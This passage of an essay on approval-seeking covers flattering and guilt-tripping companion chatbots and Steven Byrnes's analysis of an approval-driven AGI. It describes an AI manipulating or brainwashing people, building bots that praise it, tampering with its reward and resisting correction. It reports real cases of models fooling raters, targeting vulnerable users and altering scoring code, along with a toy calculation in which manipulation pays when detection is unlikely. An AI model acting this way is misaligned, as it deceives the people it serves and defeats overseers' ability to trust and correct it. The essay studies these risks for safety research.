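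Someone who hears nothing kind from anyone else may reasonably prefer an insincere compliment to none. The compliment need not deceive them, just as a birthday card doesn't deceive its reader. The stronger worry is that chatbots will gradually replace human company, and a week is too short to find out whether they do.

#### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The longest of these trials came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one mode (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and one type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended).

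The voice versions at first seemed better than text at limiting loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but somewhat less emotional dependence than open-ended ones. Neither pattern suggests that an affectionate manner is simply good or bad for people.

The best-known finding is that people who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random, but participants decided how long to talk, so loneliness may have led people to talk more. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the results can't show whether four weeks without one would have been better. ChatGPT is also not a companion app, although some people use it as one.

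Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed more than 1,100 Character.AI users for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025). People with fewer friends were more likely to use it for companionship, and people who used it that way reported lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively. Companions may make people unhappy, or people who are already unhappy may be more likely to look for them. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give companions to a random group of lonely people for many months and compare them with others still waiting for one.

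#### Goodbyes

A company that earns money from attention has a reason to keep its users talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In roughly two out of five, the app responded with an emotional tactic. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty, and others hinted at something the user would miss by leaving.

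The researchers then tried the tactics on 3,300 American adults. Some tactics produced up to 14 times as much activity after the goodbye as an ordinary farewell did. People stayed mostly because they were curious or annoyed, not because they were enjoying themselves, and they became more inclined to stop using the app.

When an app makes users feel guilty for saying goodbye, it displays disappointment that nobody feels. This is counterfeit disapproval, like the boos of a claque. If Byrnes is right that people find the displeasure of someone they care about punishing in itself, staying a little longer would bring relief. One of the apps, Flourish, which is meant to support well-being, did not use these tactics, so they are a choice by the companies and not an unavoidable result of the technology.

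### Rules for companion chatbots

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has applied since 1 January 2026. If a reasonable person might think a chatbot was human, the company must say clearly that the chatbot is not. The company must also have a procedure for responding to users who talk about suicide. When it knows a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break.

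An earlier draft would have required companies to take steps against rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use the chatbot more, but legislators removed this before the bill passed. The final law doesn't mention flattery, so an app may still flatter lonely users every day, provided they know it is an app. If the Stanford results apply to companions, the duty to disclose will do little to reduce the flattery's influence, because approval influenced people about equally whether they thought it came from a person or an AI.

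China's rules on human-like AI services took effect in July 2026. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 focused on dependence. It required companies to warn users against excessive use and to intervene when they showed signs of addiction or extreme emotion. It also banned emotional manipulation that harms users' mental health, which might cover a farewell designed to make someone feel guilty. The draft would probably have allowed undeserved compliments unless they were part of such manipulation.

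## Whether an approval-driven AGI would make its own approval

An AGI that wanted approval might produce counterfeit approval for itself, as a flattering chatbot does for its user. Byrnes considers this possibility for brain-like AGI, which would work by the learning and reward principles of the human brain. Nobody has built one, but its source code would include a function that computes reward, which its programmers could write however they liked.

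*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* assumes that the builders already have a working but ruthless system, which lies whenever a lie brings more reward. Byrnes considers giving it Sympathy Reward, so that other people's happiness would please it. But a powerful AGI with only that drive might strap everyone to tables and drip heroin into them. He would add Approval Reward because in humans it also leads to pride, respect for other people's wishes and willingness to follow norms.

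An AGI driven by approval could earn it by doing good work. It might also find ways to get approval it hadn't earned, some much more dangerous than others.

### Imagining it

The easiest way to make one's own approval is to picture an approving audience. Byrnes thinks people do this constantly, because shifting their attention slightly towards how they look to others brings a little reward. He guesses that many people do it "10,000 times a day", though this would be hard to check, since he says people may not notice the habit in themselves. When someone he respects compliments one of his essays, he gets an urge to reread it, and he now thinks he is picturing that person enjoying each paragraph.

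Byrnes describes the reward from imagined approval as a faint echo of the real thing. Suppose each imagined glance is worth a thousandth of a real compliment. A person who imagines 10,000 glances a day and receives ten real compliments then gets half her approval from imagination. An AGI that thought a hundred times faster could imagine a million glances a day, worth 1,000 compliments. If people still gave it only ten real ones, imagination would supply 99 per cent of its approval.

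An AGI that could reward itself by imagining approval might lose interest in real people. Humans can get only limited reward this way, because an imagined friend reacts roughly as we expect the real one to. Someone who has just told a lie can't easily picture his honest friends admiring him for it. An AGI would face the same limit only if the people it imagined stayed close to the real ones, which probably requires it to keep meeting real people.

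### Keeping only flatterers near

Byrnes sees two reasons why powerful people often surround themselves with flunkies. They can choose their company, and they enjoy being around people who admire them. Their subordinates also want approval, especially from someone important, so even a frank adviser may gradually become a flatterer. Byrnes considers himself unusually frank, but on the few occasions when he has talked to famous people he admires, he has felt a strong pull to please them.

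An AGI that dealt with millions of people could choose whose opinions it heard. Without telling any lies, it could give admirers quick, thorough answers and make critics wait until they left. If 600 people in 1,000 sincerely like its work, and it listens to only ten of those 600, it hears unanimous praise. Each compliment is sincere, but the AGI would have heard the same praise if only those ten had liked its work.

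People also escape disapproval by ignoring critics, or by regarding them as enemies or as unimportant. Byrnes suggests that programmers could lock the AGI's friend-or-enemy setting so that it treated everyone as a friend. The AGI could then no longer dismiss critics as enemies, but it could still ignore them.

The pleasure of easy praise may wear off, though. Another researcher asked Byrnes what stops friends from admiring one another all day. Byrnes replied that little is at stake with a friend who will admire him whatever he does, so he takes her for granted and tries to impress someone else.

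If that is right, honest admiration would lose its value along with flattery once an AGI became so powerful that no human could help or harm it, because it would have little at stake with anyone. Programmers could prevent this by permanently setting the importance of people to a high level, but then flatterers' praise might never lose its value either.

### Manipulating real people

How an AGI would manipulate people depends on when their approval counts. If it wants them to like its answer right away, Byrnes expects it to be sycophantic. His example is an AGI asked for a plan to make superintelligent AI safe. Experts disagree about such plans, so some of them must be convinced by plans that would fail. The AGI could please these experts with another plan that would fail.

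*Notes on technical alignment* includes a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist, who represent two sides of Byrnes's own thinking. If the AGI wants people to be pleased in the long run, the pessimist expects it to try to take over the world and brainwash them. Once it controlled their beliefs, it would no longer have to win them over with every answer, as a flatterer does. He adds that the AGI might go on to alter human brains so that they could feel more admiration than anyone has ever felt. Byrnes's essay *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* mentions a cruder method, in which the AGI kidnaps people's families to force them to give positive feedback.

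An AGI could learn to manipulate people even if its programmers rewarded it only when Hugh, a decent man, approved. Sometimes Hugh approves because the AGI was honest, sometimes because it was clever, and occasionally because it fooled him. The only thing these cases have in common is that Hugh expressed approval, so the AGI learns to want that. Byrnes also expects it to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because how it comes across affects Hugh's reaction immediately. If so, programmers can't solve the problem by stopping training early, before the AGI discovers tricks.

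The order may depend on the task. When Hugh can easily check an answer, being right is probably the simplest way to seem right. The danger is greater when he can't check, as with the plan for superintelligence.

A brainwashed Hugh would sincerely admire the AGI, so his praise would reflect what he thinks. But it would still be counterfeit, like the teacher's "Excellent", because he would praise the AGI whatever it did.

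### Building artificial admirers

An AGI that can write software could also make programs that praise it, as SocialAI's users do when they choose a crowd of fans. There is a simple argument that this would be pointless:

1. Approval Reward depends on the belief that somebody is pleased with you.
2. The AGI built the bots and knows that they feel nothing.
3. Their praise therefore brings it no reward.

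The first premise leaves out part of Byrnes's mechanism, in which crude detectors respond to faces and voices before any belief is involved. In an AGI, he would replace these detectors with ordinary pattern-recognition software, such as a program that detects human speech. A bot with a human-sounding voice could trigger that program.

Beliefs can also be slow to change a gut reaction. Byrnes imagines sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. He would still be anxious, even though he would be sure it couldn't get out. He uses this example to explain why people feel uneasy about breaking a rule even when nobody will ever find out. Similarly, an AGI might enjoy its bots' praise a little despite knowing the praise was empty, as some people in short experiments enjoyed a computer's flattery.

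Byrnes speculates that until some time between about 1300 and 800 BC, adults in the Near East reacted to realistic images as if they were alive. Mesopotamians fed and dressed their statues and took them to visit other idols. If he is right, culture helps determine what seems like a person, and a society can be wrong about this for centuries. He worries that an AGI might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears, and an AGI that did so might also care about their approval.

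The second premise fails if the AGI builds admirers that have minds. It would then correctly believe that they admired it, even though it had designed them to admire anything. So the argument works only if the reward depends entirely on accurate beliefs, and even then it rules out only mindless admirers.

### Ten people and a thousand bots

In a toy example with illustrative numbers, an AGI has three options. It can do honest work for ten people, each of whom will admire it with probability 0.6. It can build 1,000 bots that praise it. Or it can manipulate the ten people so that each admires it with probability 0.99. Each admirer is worth 1.

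| What the AGI does | Reward counts approval cues | Reward tracks belief about minds | The same, but each bot leaks 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work for 10 people | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1,000 praising bots | 1,000 | 0 | 10 |
| Manipulating the 10 people | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

Bots produce more reward than honest work if the reward counts cues of approval, and none if it depends on what the AGI believes about other minds. But suppose the AGI responds to each bot as if it were one-hundredth of a person. A thousand bots are then worth 10 people, and 600 are enough to match the 6 whose approval honest work would win. Lowering the fraction only raises the number of bots needed. At 0.0001, the AGI would need more than 60,000 to come out ahead, which might not be many for a system that can copy software.

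It also matters whether the leak is a faint pleasure that every bot reliably produces or the AGI's doubt about whether its bots have minds. If it is doubt, and the AGI thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that they do, the 10 in the table is the average of a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 and a 99 per cent chance of nothing.

This matters for one reader's proposal, in reply to *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, to make AIs averse to risk. Suppose the AGI values an outcome at the square root of the reward, so that each extra admirer adds less than the one before. Honest work is then worth about 2.4. The small chance that all the bots have minds is worth only 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.3, so the AGI chooses honest work. But if the bots reliably produce a total pleasure of 10, they are worth √10, or about 3.2, and the AGI prefers them despite its risk aversion.

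Manipulation scores higher than honest work in every column, because the ten people have minds and the AGI correctly believes that they admire it. A reward based on belief depends on whether the admiration exists, but to rule out manipulation it would also have to depend on how the AGI got it.

Fear of being caught would help only up to a point. Suppose that if the ten people discovered the manipulation, all of them would despise the AGI, which would be worth −10. With a probability p of being caught, manipulation brings:

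expected reward = 9.9 × (1 − p) − 10 × p

This is more than 6 whenever p is below about 20 per cent. A clumsy AGI would do better to stay honest, but once it became skilful enough, it would do better by manipulating people.

### Tampering with the reward

The AGI's most direct method would be to bypass admirers and change the process that computes its reward. In 2011 Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau analysed a similar incentive using an imaginary device called the delusion box, which sits between an agent and the world and lets the agent rewrite everything it perceives.

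Ring and Orseau compared four idealised agents. An agent that maximises the reward it perceives would set the box to show the highest possible reward. A goal-seeking agent that judges success by what it perceives would make the box show that the goal had been achieved. An agent that wants to predict its perceptions would use the box to make them perfectly predictable. Only a knowledge-seeking agent has no lasting use for the box, because it can't learn about the world from perceptions it created itself.

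An approval-driven agent of the first kind could have the box show a cheering crowd. Building bots to praise it is a milder version, in which the AGI falsifies only its experience of approval. The knowledge-seeking agent partly resembles the AGI that Byrnes tentatively favours, which would enjoy working out the truth and telling people about it. But he doesn't think curiosity is enough, and in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* he writes that a curiosity drive makes an AGI's motives worse.

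#### Judging the future by present aims

Tom Everitt and colleagues later studied how to design agents with no reason to tamper. One of their solutions is for the agent to judge a plan by its present reward function, even if the plan would change that function:

value of a plan = what today's reward function gives to the future that the plan would produce

Suppose today's function rewards the AGI when people admire it, and the AGI considers rewriting the function so that it always returns 1,000. The new function would value that future at 1,000, but the AGI decides using today's function, which values it at zero because nobody in it admires the AGI. So the AGI leaves the function alone.

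People often refuse things that would change what they want. Byrnes describes a man who has spent years on a project to prevent nuclear war. Someone offers him a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is. He refuses because he wants the project to succeed, and the drug would make him stop caring about it. Byrnes has never smoked because he doesn't want to get addicted.

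This solution depends on what the agent wants now. If an AGI has learned to want reward itself, it has a reason to tamper with its reward function. Byrnes expects such an agent to change the function to return infinity while protecting its desire for reward.

An agent that protects its present aims may also resist programmers who try to correct them. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward makes people less stubborn about their aims, since they often welcome a change in their desires if the people they admire would approve. The same openness might make an AGI less careful to protect good aims. It would probably not expect its programmers to admire it for rewriting its own reward, but it could come to prefer approval from someone else.

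Judging by present aims also doesn't protect an agent from false perceptions. Everitt and colleagues treat these as a separate problem, and one of their remedies is to base reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. In the toy example, this means tracking beliefs about minds instead of counting cues. That change makes the bots worthless if nothing leaks, but it leaves manipulation at 9.9.

### Should the approval detector keep learning?

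Some part of the AGI has to recognise which things are people and whether they are pleased with it. Programmers could let this detector keep learning throughout the AGI's life or stop its learning at some point. Byrnes calls this the "visceral reaction updating dilemma" and finds both options intuitively unacceptable.

#### If it keeps learning

A detector that learns needs corrections, and the AGI will gradually learn any mistakes in them. Suppose the detector at first counts a bot as 0.01 of a person. The speech-recognition software detects the bot's voice and labels the bot a person, and each encounter moves the detector a tenth of the way towards that label. After ten encounters, the bot counts as about 0.65 of a person. Ten bots would then count for more than the honest work, whereas before the AGI needed more than 600.

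The same learning would help if the labels were correct. If programmers marked the bot as "not a person" each time, ten encounters would reduce the leak to about 0.0035, and the AGI would need more than 1,700 bots. But programmers can't label everything an AGI might invent, because it may invent cases they never considered.

#### If it stops learning

A detector that has stopped learning keeps its old mistakes, though it won't pick up new ones. The AGI could search for whatever triggers the detector most strongly, much as researchers have produced bizarre images that get the highest possible score from an image-recognition program. If it found a bot design that the detector counted as half a person, 13 bots would be enough to beat the ten people.

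The AGI's other ideas would also keep changing. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* points out that a concept such as helpfulness is a set of loose associations, which can conflict in unfamiliar cases. For example, it is unclear whether talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of his faith helps him. A person can keep consulting her own moral feelings about such a case, but an AGI with a frozen concept might settle the question almost at random.

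#### The human compromise

Byrnes thinks the part of the human brain that recognises other people learns only while a person seems to be present. At other times it still works but doesn't change.

He illustrates this with an all-powerful being who offers him a bubble tea to give his wife in exchange for vaporising a planet of happy aliens. Nobody would find out, but he would refuse because the thought of the aliens' suffering distresses him. His compassion might fade if it kept learning from cases in which he hurt someone far away and nothing bad happened to him. Because that learning is switched off, most people don't learn to betray absent friends.

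The human compromise gives less protection against bots. Learning switches on when something looks and sounds like a person, as a good bot does, so the system would learn from the bot exactly when the labels were wrong.

In *Notes on technical alignment*, Byrnes leans towards letting the learning continue, mainly because humans already live that way. He hopes the AGI would use foresight to protect the values it cared about. He would also start by having it think and talk to people, but not invent and use new technology, so that it met fewer unfamiliar situations. This would only reduce the problem, because an AGI could change its concepts a great deal just by thinking about philosophy.

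### Pride in one's conduct

The pessimist in Byrnes's dialogue argues that approval keeps people honest only because they might be caught. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines someone finding out and feels ashamed. A sufficiently capable AGI could tell lies that nobody would detect, so imagining discovery would no longer stop it. In the toy example, p would fall well below 20 per cent.

The optimist replies that people also take pride in what they are like. For example, someone may care how a cartoon character would judge him, and he can't brainwash the character into liking him because it doesn't exist. The pessimist replies that some people write fan fiction in which their favourite character compliments them. The optimist dismisses this as very uncommon.

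The optimist's better evidence comes from Byrnes's own feelings. He worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. But if he is sure he is right, he hardly minds publicly contradicting someone who will think less of him for it. If he only wanted approval, he should feel the opposite in both cases. He concludes that he takes pride in being honest and correct. This is one man's introspection, and he calls himself more neurotic than most, but it suggests that a motive rooted in approval can become partly independent of it.

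#### How large the pride would have to be

In the toy example, manipulation brings 3.9 more than honest work. Pride would prevent it if the AGI's shame at seeing itself as a manipulator outweighed that gain. With ten million people instead of ten, the gain would be 3.9 million, and a fixed amount of shame would no longer be enough. The shame would have to grow with the number of people wronged, or the AGI would have to refuse to consider such plans at all.

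The pessimist doubts that pride would last. People sometimes go badly wrong when they are isolated or have unchecked power, so he thinks they need occasional real approval and disapproval to maintain their standards. The optimist answers that Lee Kuan Yew, who led Singapore for decades, stayed fairly sane and humble. One politician is weak evidence, and Lee did not have absolute power. The optimist adds that if humans need such reminders, programmers might find the setting responsible and change it. The pessimist thinks the need follows from the updating dilemma, because standards that nobody corrects will drift.

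Pride might also fail slowly, because an AGI too proud to break social norms could gradually change them until they allowed what it wanted. The optimist expects a foresighted AGI to notice this pattern and disapprove of it. He says human societies drift without anyone planning it, but a single powerful AGI could plan ahead.

Byrnes sides partly with the optimist. He believes some motives of this kind can survive a huge imbalance of power, but only if the designers set them up the right way. He is wary of giving the AGI a person to impress, as with Hugh, and would rather start from something it already enjoys. If it disliked being confused and loved working things out, it might come to admire people who think clearly, and then take pride in being like them. He admits that the plan is convoluted and that he doesn't fully understand the mechanism.

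An AGI's pride may not need to work as human pride does. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's scruples only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. But the essay acknowledges that an AI with long-term goals might find a harmful plan that its scruples allow.

### Models that fooled their raters

No one can test these ideas on a brain-like AGI, but researchers have seen simpler systems manipulate raters and tamper with scores. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers trained a simulated robot hand using people's judgments of short video clips. The hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball, so that it seemed to be holding the ball. It had learned only that this position earned good ratings, and was too simple to want anyone's admiration.

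In 2024, Marcus Williams and colleagues trained language models on ratings from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. The models learned to manipulate those users for better ratings. Even when only a small minority were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise them and treated everyone else normally, so an average over all users could easily have hidden the problem. Some attempts to train the manipulation away made it subtler.

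These models were small by today's standards, and the users were simulated. But later evidence fits the pattern, including GPT-4o's flattery and the 2026 experiments by Shapira and colleagues. In 2025 the testing organisation METR also reported that leading models sometimes altered the code that scored or timed their work.

Another 2025 result bears on pride. Anthropic found that a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive people in unrelated situations. When the researchers told it during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. This may be because a model that breaks a rule comes to act like the kind of character who breaks rules. If so, something like a self-image can improve or worsen a model's behaviour.

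#### How a brain-like AGI would differ

Language models get most of their abilities by imitating text written by people who wanted approval, so they can act as if they want it too. Byrnes doesn't expect such models to become AGI. A brain-like AGI would not pick up Approval Reward by imitation, so it would lack the drive unless programmers wrote it into the code. He says nobody yet knows how to do that.

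Language models and brain-like AGIs also differ in when they learn from reward. Developers usually train a language model on ratings before releasing it, so a user's compliment doesn't immediately change the model. A brain-like AGI would keep learning from reward as long as it ran, so it could discover a new source of approval after its release and come to prefer it.

The ratings in these experiments also depended on what the model produced, whereas Approval Reward would depend partly on what the AGI was thinking, so an imagined audience could trigger it. The experiments are therefore most informative about manipulation and tampering, and they offer little evidence on whether an AGI would be satisfied with imagined praise or enjoy the company of its own bots. Researchers could study those questions long before anyone builds an AGI, using a small simulated world and a simple learning agent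 whose own predictions could trigger its reward. The agent could choose between a few people who were hard to please and any number of bots that always praised it.
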